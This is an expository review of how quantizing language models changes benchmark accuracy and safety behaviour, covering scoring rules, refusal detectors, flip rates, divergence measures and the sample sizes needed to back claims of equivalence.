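Abbas and colleagues measured the effect of quantization under two scoring rules. They tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, each at 16 bits, in LLM.int8() and in NF4, on the same multiple-choice items. In cloze scoring, the software appends each option to the question separately and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability, so the options never appear together in the prompt. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options and the software picks the most probable letter.

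The starkest disagreement came from SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 items of HaluEval, a test that here asks the model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. The measured effect of 4-bit quantization was:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, total log-probability | +0.8 |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
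| Lettered, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

All but the +0.8 are statistically significant. About 14% of the answers changed under the first rule, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so sampling noise can't explain the 23-point spread. An auditor could have reported a large improvement, no detectable change or severe damage, depending on the rule.

Abbas and colleagues compared the changes measured by cloze and lettered scoring across 64 combinations of eight models, two precisions and four sets of items. The correlation between the two methods was only 0.10. Noise lowers any such correlation, so they estimated each method's reliability by splitting each set of items into random halves 1,000 times and checking how well the method agreed with itself. Reliability was 0.70 for cloze and 0.84 for lettered scoring. If both methods measured the same quantity, their correlation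 should be about √(0.70 × 0.84), or 0.77. The two methods are therefore measuring largely different changes.

The significant results were no more consistent. Eighteen changes were significant under at least one method, and ten of these had the same direction under both, about as many as expected by chance. Six changes were significant under both methods, and three of those went in opposite directions.

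Models' preference for an answer position explains part of the disagreement. HaluEval's released order always puts the correct answer first, and SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in the reverse. NF4 quantization made five of the eight models choose the first option more often and the other three less often. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, also puts the correct answer first in its released order. On that benchmark, quantization had a significant effect in 10 of 32 tests with lettered scoring and in none of 48 with cloze scoring.

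Lettered and cloze scoring still disagreed when Abbas and colleagues placed every option in every position and averaged the results, with a correlation of only 0.13. Part of the remaining gap may arise because lettered scoring requires the model to compare the options and connect its choice to a letter, a skill that quantization could damage separately from knowledge of the answer. In cloze scoring, the total log-probability favors short options, but averaging per token largely removes that advantage.

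For small models, Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring under several such normalizations, and they would treat an effect as established only if all of them agree in direction and significance. Of the ten effects that were significant under the average per token, only one was also significant under both of the other cloze rules they tried, though none reversed direction significantly. The standard is strict, because a real but modest effect can easily miss significance under one of three rules, but it guards against trying several rules and reporting the one with the most welcome result. An auditor whose product presents lettered options to the model still needs to know how lettered answers change.

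### From small models to larger ones

Most of the clear interactions come from models with fewer than two billion weights. Abbas and colleagues tested no larger models and say they can't tell whether the effects shrink as models get larger. There are reasons to expect that the effects usually do.

Quantization tends to damage larger models less, and this damage drives the interactions. In the results of Paxton and colleagues, averaged over five prompts, 4-bit weights lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3 models by 4.5 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.8 at 4 billion and 0.3 at 12 billion. The pattern isn't reliable, though, since in the Qwen3 family the loss was 0.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.2 at 8 billion.

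The loss under any one template also cannot exceed the discordance rate for that template. In the case study by Kübler and colleagues, the 70-billion-weight Llama in FP8 disagreed with its baseline on 3.2% of items. If that rate is similar under other templates, the loss under each is at most about 3.2 points, which rules out a spread like SmolLM2's. Their working 4-bit builds disagreed with the baseline on 11% to 13% of items, so larger losses and a wider spread are possible.

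Position preference matters most when a model doesn't know the answer. Of the two models Khan and colleagues tested, the larger lost 5.6 points at 4 bits with one answer order and 4.4 with four orders averaged, a difference of 1.2 points. The smaller model lost 14.3 and 7.0, a difference of 7.3. A large model may still behave like a small one on a benchmark that is very hard for it, so the baseline's score is a better warning sign than its number of weights. Being good at answering with letters doesn't fully protect a model either. SmolLM2-1.7B scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring on ARC-Easy, yet it produced the +9.8 and the −13.6 on HaluEval.

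Some evidence of interaction comes from larger models. Fu and colleagues tested six quantized builds of two Llama models, with 8 and 13 billion weights, on TruthfulQA. They scored each build with and without DoLa, a method that computes a model's probabilities by contrasting its later layers with its earlier ones. On a measure that compares the probabilities of the true and false answers, the builds lost between 1.0 and 9.2 points with ordinary scoring. When DoLa was applied to both the builds and their baselines, the results ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.4, and the loss shrank or vanished for all six. The six builds share two baselines and one set of 817 questions, so their results are far from independent, and Fu and colleagues give no standard errors. Still, the two largest losses, 7.0 and 9.2 points for the 2-bit builds, fell to 2.1 and 2.4, and sampling noise is unlikely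 to explain reductions that large.

The numbers from the small models therefore shouldn't serve as estimates of σ_t for a model with 70 billion weights, but they do rule out the assumption that it is zero. To make a claim beyond one template, an auditor of a large model has to measure the interaction on that model by running the baseline and the build on the same items under several templates.

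## Safety and other outcomes that accuracy leaves out

An audit with enough items and several templates can show that quantization barely lowers accuracy. Many operators also need the model to refuse harmful requests, avoid repeating falsehoods and treat social groups alike. Refusal is a different outcome measured on different prompts, so a tight bound on the loss of accuracy would be informative about it only if quantized models that kept their accuracy also reliably kept their safety behavior.

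*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger) compared 17 compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The rank correlation between retained performance and retained truthfulness was 0.73, so accuracy is some guide to truthfulness. For safety the correlation was −0.04, a null result from a small sample, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.45. Only six of the 17 models were quantized. The others had been pruned or distilled, which are different ways to shrink a model.

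Llama-3.1-8B in 4-bit GPTQ scored 61.36% on MMLU, against 61.38% for the baseline, but kept only 84% of the baseline's safety score. The AWQ build of the same model kept 98%. The safety score combines refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Stable text quality, fewer refusals

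In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for more such builds by measuring quality and safety on the same 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have about 1 to 7 billion weights. Six combinations served as baselines. The other 45 were 34 GGUF builds at about 2 to 8 bits and 11 AWQ or GPTQ builds at 4 bits.

Each combination was run on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality measures include BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a text with that of a reference. The safety prompts came from TruthfulQA, BBQ, AdvBench (a collection of plainly harmful requests) and a set of jailbreaks. Every drop in the refusal rate that Kadadekar lists is a multiple of 1/220, so the rate was apparently calculated from 220 of the 468 safety prompts.

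Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met both conditions:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
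| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Sampling noise can't explain drops this large. If a build and its baseline disagreed on 20% of the 220 prompts, the standard error would be about 3 points, and even the smallest drop in the table would be four times that.

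The quality measure is a weaker part of the study. Two 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B scored higher on it than the original model, which is strange given that they had lost three quarters of its bits. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3*, from the research project behind the paper, attributes these gains to degenerate, repetitive output. An accuracy test might well have revealed the problem. When Lee and colleagues quantized the same model to 4 bits, its average over six older benchmarks fell by 5.7 points with AWQ and 10.1 with GPTQ, and its score on GSM8K math problems fell by 15 points with AWQ and 25 with GPTQ.

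The Llama-3.2-3B builds are therefore more troubling than the ones at the top of the table. Lee and colleagues' versions of that model lost only 1.7 and 1.8 points on the same six benchmarks, and an audit of 500 items would usually miss drops that small. If Kadadekar's builds lost similarly little accuracy, an ordinary accuracy audit would have passed them even though they had lost a fifth or more of their refusals.

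Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, using 36 pairings of measures. Every pairing had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This adds little, because if quality and safety were unrelated, each pairing would still have about a 97% chance of showing both signs across six models.

### Formats, software and judges

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, compared with two of the 34 GGUF builds, both of which used 2 or 3 bits per weight. The study's main judge, a language model called Gemma 3 12B, recorded changes in refusal of up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. The largest change it recorded was 2.7 points among the six builds in Q4_K_M, a common GGUF format that uses somewhat more than 4 bits per weight.

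The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the others in AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. A difference in how these programs prepare the prompt could also change how often a model refuses. *Technical Report 137*, a later report from the same project, Banterhearts, could not show that any two serving programs were equivalent in safety within 3 points, so the software remains a possible cause. Running the 16-bit model in each program would separate the effect of the software from that of the format.

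The size of the effect also depends on how refusals are counted. The rates in the table apparently come from a program that searches for typical refusal phrases, and the judge's labels give different rates. For Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, the two methods differed by 65 points. By the judge's labels, the refusal rate changed by no more than 8.2 points in any 3-bit GGUF build, so the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B would not have met the 10-point threshold.

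Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 responses. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and on 91.1% of the AdvBench responses, and none of the nine builds changed category. A quirk of the first judge is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But two language models can make the same mistakes, for example on replies that open with a disclaimer and then comply, and Kadadekar had no human labels to check them against.

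### Correcting a refusal detector with human labels

Abbas and colleagues gave the 520 AdvBench requests to the eight small models of their scoring experiment, and first counted refusals by searching the first 200 characters of each response for 30 phrases. They had two people label a sample of 90 responses, and this detector found only a third of the refusals in it. It missed one model family's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe, and others because they began after a long preamble. The sample deliberately overrepresented these failures, but even in the rest of the sample the detector found only 60% of refusals.

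A corrected detector found 80% of the refusals in the sample. By its count, NF4 quantization lowered the refusal rate across all eight models by 4.7 points, from 58.0% to 53.3%. SmolLM2-1.7B, whose rate fell by 18.5 points, accounts for half of that drop. The refusal rate fell significantly in four models and changed by no more than 1.2 points in the other four.

To correct the remaining errors, Abbas and colleagues sorted all responses into four cells, according to whether the detector found a refusal and whether Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, found harm. The human labels give the share of true refusals in each cell. The estimated refusal rate at a given precision is then

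Σ (share of responses in the cell at that precision) × (share of true refusals in the cell)

summed over the four cells. This puts the fall in refusal at 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 4.4. The same calculation for harmful compliance, in which the model at least partly does what a harmful request asks, gives a rise of 2.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.5. So of the 4.7 points that the detector recorded, 2.6 became harmful compliance, 1.0 became replies that neither refused nor helped, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed.

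These intervals are narrow for 90 labels. The interval for the rate of harmful compliance at 16 bits, from 18.9% to 37.2%, is ten times as wide. The first intervals are narrower because they are based on the assumption that the share of true refusals or harmful replies within a cell is the same at both precisions. Any error in that share then affects both rates almost equally and nearly cancels in the difference.

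The assumption would fail if quantization changed the replies in ways that the detector and Llama Guard miss, such as making harmful replies vaguer. A 2.6-point drop at 4 bits in the share of harmful replies in every cell would erase the estimated rise, and an equal increase would double it. The 51 labeled responses from the two precisions are far too few to rule out either, since they give an estimated shift of 4.9 points with an interval from −23 to 31. Narrowing that interval to ±2.6 points would take about 5,500 labels, or fewer if only the responses whose outcome changed were labeled.

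WildGuard, a larger classifier that found 95% of the refusals in the labeled sample, provides some support. It measured a 4.2-point drop in refusals, and its results matched the corrected detector's on the direction of the change in all eight models. The direction of the average effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is less certain than the interval suggests.

### Studies that find little or mixed change

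Others have found 4-bit models about as safe as their baselines. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, with about 2,000 responses for each combination of model, precision and temperature. A group of six models judged the responses. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest baseline, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal consider temperature the larger risk, because at high temperatures vulnerable models often refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next.

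A steady refusal rate can also hide changes in both directions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) includes a test of models with quantized key-value caches on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, or seven requests. But the model started to comply with 23 requests it used to refuse, and to refuse 16 it used to comply with. With so few changes, the difference is not significant under a McNemar test, though an operator who knows which requests are dangerous might still care about the 23. At 2 bits, the refusal rate fell to 18.4%, a drop that is obvious from the overall rate.

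Averaging across models also hides changes in individual models. Abbas and colleagues measured how often their models refused 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. At 4 bits, the average refusal rate rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose by 22.4 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 15.2 points.

The results for social bias are similarly mixed. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 85,000 questions from 13 datasets and tested 50 quantized versions of ten models. After correction for multiple testing, 11.4% of the changes in overall bias scores were significant, with about as many improvements as deteriorations. About 2% of the scores changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% at 4 bits.

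Individual answers changed more often than the scores. On BBQ, 13% to 14% of answers changed even where the overall score did not move significantly, mostly on questions where the model had been unsure. In a set of multi-turn conversations, 21% changed, but that figure depends on Llama Guard's classification of replies as biased or unbiased. On some datasets with free-form replies, only 40% to 55% of the changes detected this way were real, so Hua and colleagues treat those counts as upper limits.

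Some groups fared worse than the overall score suggests. The rate of biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in one build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the rate for short people fell by 14.1 points in one build of Qwen2.5-14B. These figures come from different models, although Hua and colleagues describe them as a spread of up to 33 points within one model. Averaged over the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were +7 and −10.3 points. The 18.6- and 14.1-point changes are also extremes picked from many groups and builds, so some of their size is probably noise.

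English-language tests may miss some of the safety lost to quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that quantization reduced safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English.

### Why the results differ

Some of these studies report conflicting results for the same model. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B fell by more than 60 points, but when Abbas and colleagues quantized that model to NF4, the outcome changed on only 0.8% of the AdvBench requests. Model size can't explain the difference, since both results are for the same 1B model.

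Each build has its own rounding errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether it matters which errors a build has or only how large they are. With the default 4-bit rounding of the program mlx-lm, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% at 16 bits. In a different test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Here the change went the other way for Qwen2.5-3B, which produced harmful content for 24.2% of 562 requests, up from 18.0%. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

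Kaya then made altered copies of the two models that had changed. In some copies he or she shuffled the rounding errors within each block of 64 weights, and in others replaced them with random noise of the same size. Over six copies per model, the average change in compliance was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both compatible with zero. Reversing the sign of every real error pushed the estimates in the opposite direction, and scaling the errors up or down changed the behavior roughly in proportion. The shifts therefore came mostly from the particular pattern of errors. Six copies give only a rough estimate, though, and two of the three shuffled copies of Llama moved by 6 to 7 points in the same direction as the real build.

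If the pattern matters, two methods that use the same number of bits can affect one model differently. Kaya's AWQ build of Qwen2.5-3B reproduced the rise in harmful replies, while the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B showed almost no change. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, which is consistent with the small changes Kadadekar found for that format. However, Kaya's intervals include shifts of 4 to 6 points.

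The pattern also explains why general measures of damage are poor guides. When Kaya halved the rounding errors in Llama-3.2-3B, the probability the model assigned to ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. The full 4-bit build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

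Detectors and prompts account for more of the disagreement. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to Kaya's automated judge, but by 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33) according to Kaya's own labels. Most replies were cut off at 128 tokens, and the judge tended to miss those that had only begun to comply. Prompts matter because a model that refuses nearly everything has little room to change. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench requests at 16 bits, so a null result there is weak evidence of how the model handles jailbreaks.

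Sample size explains some of the remaining difference. With 220 prompts and a discordance rate of 15%, the minimum detectable effect is about 7 points. So Kadadekar's study could detect large drops, but not a 3.6-point drop like the one Abbas and colleagues estimated from 4,160 responses at each precision.

The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. In Kadadekar's table, the AWQ and GPTQ losses shrink from over 60 points at 1 billion weights to between 12 and 16 for Mistral-7B, but the table omits the 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-7B. Prasad and Pal found the worst damage in the model that was weakest before quantization. Hua and colleagues, however, found that bias scores did not become steadily more stable between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. An auditor has no good reason to assume that a larger model is safe from such changes, and has little evidence on how large they would be.

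### Tasks where losses concentrate

Accuracy scores can miss damage if the benchmark tests only the abilities that quantization harms least. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B that matched its baseline on MMLU fell from 30.2% to 19.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Even if a quarter of the outcomes had changed, the standard error of that 10.4-point drop would be only about 2.2 points. The same build lost 6.7 points on a multilingual version of MMLU and 3 points on a test of instruction following. The corresponding build of Qwen-2.5-7B lost 3 points on MATH-500 and 1.3 on the multilingual test.

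Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned compression methods to benchmarks like MMLU because they usually validate the methods on those benchmarks. A multiple-choice question also requires only one choice, whereas small errors can accumulate over the many steps of a long calculation.

Instruction following can suffer even at 8 bits. In Lee and colleagues' results, an 8-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-70B lost 8.8 points on IFEval and 13.7 on GPQA, while its average over the six older benchmarks fell by only 0.6 points. Two 4-bit GPTQ builds of the same model lost less than 3 points on IFEval, so the problem was probably specific to that 8-bit build.

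## Public per-item records and published claims

Even on the benchmark an auditor runs, a build can change many of its answers and keep its score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit baselines on seven benchmarks, mostly using Llama-2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy stayed within two points of the baseline, but up to 13.6% of items changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which they called flips. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused almost no flips.

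The near balance between gains and losses is surprising because, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer becomes right only if it moves to the correct one of the three remaining options. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding changes the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with small margins, and those are mostly wrong answers.

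In their figures, a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-2-13B changed 6.1% of the baseline's right answers on MMLU and 14.4% of its wrong ones. Suppose the baseline had 500 of 1,000 questions right. The build then loses about 30 of them and changes 72 wrong answers. If a third of the 72 become right, it gains 24 items, for a net loss of about 0.65 points. If 42% become right, the net loss is zero. The actual share is usually above a third, because the model is not equally likely to pick each of the three remaining options.

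### The dispute over flips

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should imitate its original, so an evaluation should measure the distance between the two as well as the accuracy of each. They propose the flip rate, which is the same as the discordance rate. As evidence that flips matter to users, they report that builds with more flips did worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4.

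Kübler and colleagues reply that answers also flip when nothing has been degraded. In reruns of an unquantized model, up to 2.8% of items flipped. The small Llama's FP8 build flipped 8.7% with no detectable loss, almost as many as the damaging FP8 cache. They tried a cutoff of 5%, a figure that Dutta and colleagues had used to describe large flip rates. It would have flagged seven of the eleven working builds, four of which showed no detectable loss, and passed the INT8 build of the 70-billion-weight Llama, which all three of their tests flagged. Their deeper objection is that nobody can say what the flip rate of a harmless build should be, although half of its flips should be from right to wrong.

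The objection about reruns has less force for the multiple-choice benchmarks that make up most of the earlier study. The plain rerun flipped no items on the four benchmarks that don't require written answers. Different hardware or software does change some answers, but quantization accounts for most of a 10% discordance rate on a multiple-choice test. The changes it causes are not necessarily harmful.

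An operator who wants to know whether the quantized build makes more mistakes than the baseline needs the net change and its interval. The discordance rate matters to an operator who has checked the baseline's answers one by one, or tuned a product around them, because it estimates how many of those checks no longer hold. The discordance rate also determines how many items the first operator needs.

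### Measures of agreement and divergence

Many people who choose among quantized builds skip benchmarks and compare the models' probabilities instead. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is the baseline's probability for a possible next token, q is the build's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and flips.

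Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested whether the divergence can also rank builds by quality. They ran 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on coding, math and other benchmarks. Over all builds, a larger divergence went with a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the builds closest to the baseline, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither of them significant. Their explanation rests on an identity:

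net change = discordance rate × (2f − 1)

where f is the share of discordant items that are gains. In the hundred-item audit with five losses and four gains, f is 4/9, which gives 9% × (−1/9), or −1 point. The divergence tracked the discordance rate even among the near-baseline builds, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it had no reliable relation to f.

The near-baseline groups had only 17 and 16 builds, so a correlation of zero is compatible with true values between about −0.5 and 0.5. These builds also score so close together that sampling noise scrambles their order, which no measure could predict well. A test on individual problems provides stronger evidence. The researchers, whose company made one of the builds tested, took programming problems that exactly one of two builds had solved. The build with the lower divergence on each problem was the one that had solved it only 42%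 to 49% of the time. A large divergence can therefore reveal a damaged build, but a small difference in divergence is no reason to prefer one good build over another.

Two papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 add further measures. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose correctness agreement, the share of items that both models get right. It is 65% in the hundred-item example. The measure is easy to misread, because items that both models get wrong count against it. From an agreement of 68.2% for a build of Mistral-7B, the paper infers that 31.8% of decisions flipped. The two accuracies were 80.8% and 71.0%, so the discordance rate was actually

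80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4%

Even that figure may not reflect quantization alone. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.1% to 64.2% on ARC at 8 bits but scored 64.5% at 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B gained 11 points on HellaSwag at 8 bits. Careful 8-bit rounding rarely causes shifts like these, so the baseline and quantized runs probably differed in more than precision.

Rababah and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. In the hundred-item example, the models agree on 91% of items and chance agreement is 57.6%, so kappa is (0.910 − 0.576)/(1 − 0.576) = 0.79. Subtracting chance agreement makes benchmarks with different accuracies easier to compare. Like the discordance rate, kappa does not show which model is better.

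*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities behind the chosen answers for five models on four benchmarks at six precisions. Its main measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p − q|, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Two 4-bit GGUF builds of Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2% and 32.1% on MMLU and flipped 2.5% and 2.9% of the items, but their distances from the baseline were 0.055 and 0.221.

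The most useful case in the per-item records shows that the discordance rate can miss the effects of quantization. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B answered "true" every time at every precision. Each scored 62.2% throughout with no flips, even if quantization had changed the probabilities. An auditor should therefore check that the baseline gives varied answers before treating zero discordance as evidence of stability.

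Qamar and colleagues compute the distance for the first token after the prompt, but the benchmark score can depend on a whole phrase. A shift between two equally good ways to begin a sentence therefore counts as divergence. They state that the distance measures fidelity to the baseline, not correctness.

### 1,707 comparisons from public records

Singh collected per-item results published by others to compare discordance with net change in practice. The results came from the archive of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes community quantizations of models from 2023, and from Neural Magic and Red Hat records for Llama-3.1 builds with 8 to 405 billion weights. Singh counted an item only if the baseline and the quantized build had received exactly the same prompt. In 36 cases the two had no items in common, which readers could not have learned from the leaderboard's scores.

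| | Leaderboard archive | Vendor records |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change, in either direction (points) | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Equivalent at a 2-point margin | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Detectably different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 11 comparisons are both equivalent and detectably different.

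Across both sources, the median discordance rate is 12.0% and the median net change is 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. Singh stresses that the ratio is 5.2 in each source, although the newer builds change far fewer answers, and concludes that net change understates the effects of both generations of methods by the same multiple. But the ratio depends heavily on the number of items. Most of the vendor comparisons are single BBH tasks with about 250 items. At a discordance rate of 4.8%, chance alone would produce a median net change of 0.93 points in such comparisons, almost the same as the observed 0.92. With 25,000 items and no true loss, the ratio would be about 50 instead of 5. In the leaderboard archive, the net changes are larger than chance would produce, so many of those builds did change in accuracy.

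In 145 of the comparisons, the build has the same accuracy as the baseline, but in 128 of these the two differ on individual items. The median discordance rate among the 145 is 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ build of a 7-billion-parameter model missed 34 of 198 geography questions that the baseline answered correctly, and correctly answered 34 others that the baseline missed. Exact ties are not rare in small samples. If gains and losses are equally likely, 68 discordant items split evenly about 10% of the time.

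Small question sets are also a major reason that such a large share of comparisons falls in the last row of the table. MMLU accounts for 1,311 of the 1,707 comparisons, and Singh counts each of its 57 subjects separately, so these apparently come from only 23 pairs of models. A subject has 246 questions on average. At that size, a build can pass an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points only if its discordance rate is below 3.6%, even when the net change is zero. Three quarters of the MMLU comparisons have a discordance rate above 9%.

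Pooling all 14,042 questions across subjects, with a discordance rate of 14%, would give a standard error of 0.32 points. Any net change below about 1.5 points would then pass the equivalence test, and any change above 0.6 points would be detectable, so every result would fall into at least one group. The 69% and 78% describe results for one subject or task at a time, so they show the limits of small audits but are a poor guide to full benchmark runs.

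### How many items each benchmark needs

Singh uses the observed discordance rates to calculate how many items an audit needs at a two-point margin if the true difference is zero. These counts suit a non-inferiority test, so the last column below shows them with the earlier correction for an equivalence test.

| Benchmark | Source | Median discordance rate | Singh's count | Corrected for equivalence |
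|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | leaderboard | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| WinoGrande | leaderboard | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| GSM8K | leaderboard | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| HellaSwag | leaderboard | 4.5% | 695 | 960 |
| MATH | vendor | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |
| IFEval | vendor | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 |
| GPQA | vendor | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| MuSR | vendor | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| All comparisons | both | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

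Even a full run of IFEval, which has only 541 items, is too small to test for non-inferiority or equivalence. GSM8K has 1,319 items, which is enough to test for non-inferiority but not equivalence.

GPQA is harder than MMLU, with a median baseline accuracy of 37% versus 49%, but needs about a third as many items. The number of items needed depends on how often the two models disagree, and a question both get wrong counts as agreement. Difficulty matters only if it makes answers less stable, as it sometimes does. In the 2024 study, 4-bit builds flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical knowledge.

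The contrast between MMLU and GPQA is confounded, however, because all the MMLU comparisons come from the leaderboard archive and all the GPQA ones from the vendor records. Part of the gap is therefore the difference between community builds from 2023 and more careful later ones. Comparisons within one source are safer. Among the vendor's builds, MATH needs almost three times as many items as GPQA. The FP8 cache that Kübler and colleagues tested shows the same contrast within a single configuration, where the discordance rate was 4.2% on GPQA and 15.9% on MATH. An auditor who uses the MMLU row to plan a test of a recent build will probably run more items than necessary, and a pilot run would give a better estimate.

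### Claims of equivalence in print

Developers usually support a claim of equivalence with a far larger evaluation than one MMLU subject. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They call FP8 "effectively lossless", put the average loss from INT8 at 1% to 3% per task, and found 4-bit weights competitive with INT8. But that total covers many builds and benchmarks, and the evidence for any one claim depends on the items used in that comparison.

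Kurtić and colleagues report most results as recovery, the quantized build's score as a percentage of the baseline's. They warn that this measure is unreliable when the baseline barely beats guessing. The FP8 build of the 8-billion-weight model has a recovery of 101.2% on the harder of two benchmark suites, which rescales every score so that guessing counts as zero. Its GPQA score rose from 3.7 to 5.7 on that scale, which would be a recovery of 154%, but the gain is only about 18 questions out of 1,192. The changes on the other five benchmarks cancel out, so the whole apparent improvement comes from GPQA.

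A reader can still check some of their results without the item-by-item records. The unpaired standard error overstates the uncertainty, but it can be calculated from just the two accuracies and the number of items. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 68.0% with the same FP8 build. The unpaired standard error is 0.56 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss is 1.2 points, and the build passes at a two-point margin. With the 4-bit build, accuracy fell to 66.9%, so the upper limit is 2.3 points and the build fails. With pairing and a discordance rate of 10%, that limit would be 1.8 points and the build would pass, so a reader needs the item-by-item records to settle close cases like this one.

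Singh audited 17 such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and excluded one because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 has a margin declared in advance. None comes with item-by-item results for the tasks it is based on, although three Red Hat model cards provide them for other tasks.

Five of the 16 claims could not be assessed. The LLM.int8() paper and a post by Meta present the main evidence for their claims only as charts, and two vLLM documents give no baseline score. The AWQ paper's claim is about image captions with graded scores, which the method cannot handle.

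Ten of the other 11 evaluations were large enough for a two-point margin. They had between 12,410 and 42,701 items, and none required more than about 6,000, even at a high estimate of discordance. All ten were still large enough after the correction for equivalence tests. They were also large enough for a one-point margin under Singh's own counts, and six were large enough for a half-point margin by the same formula.

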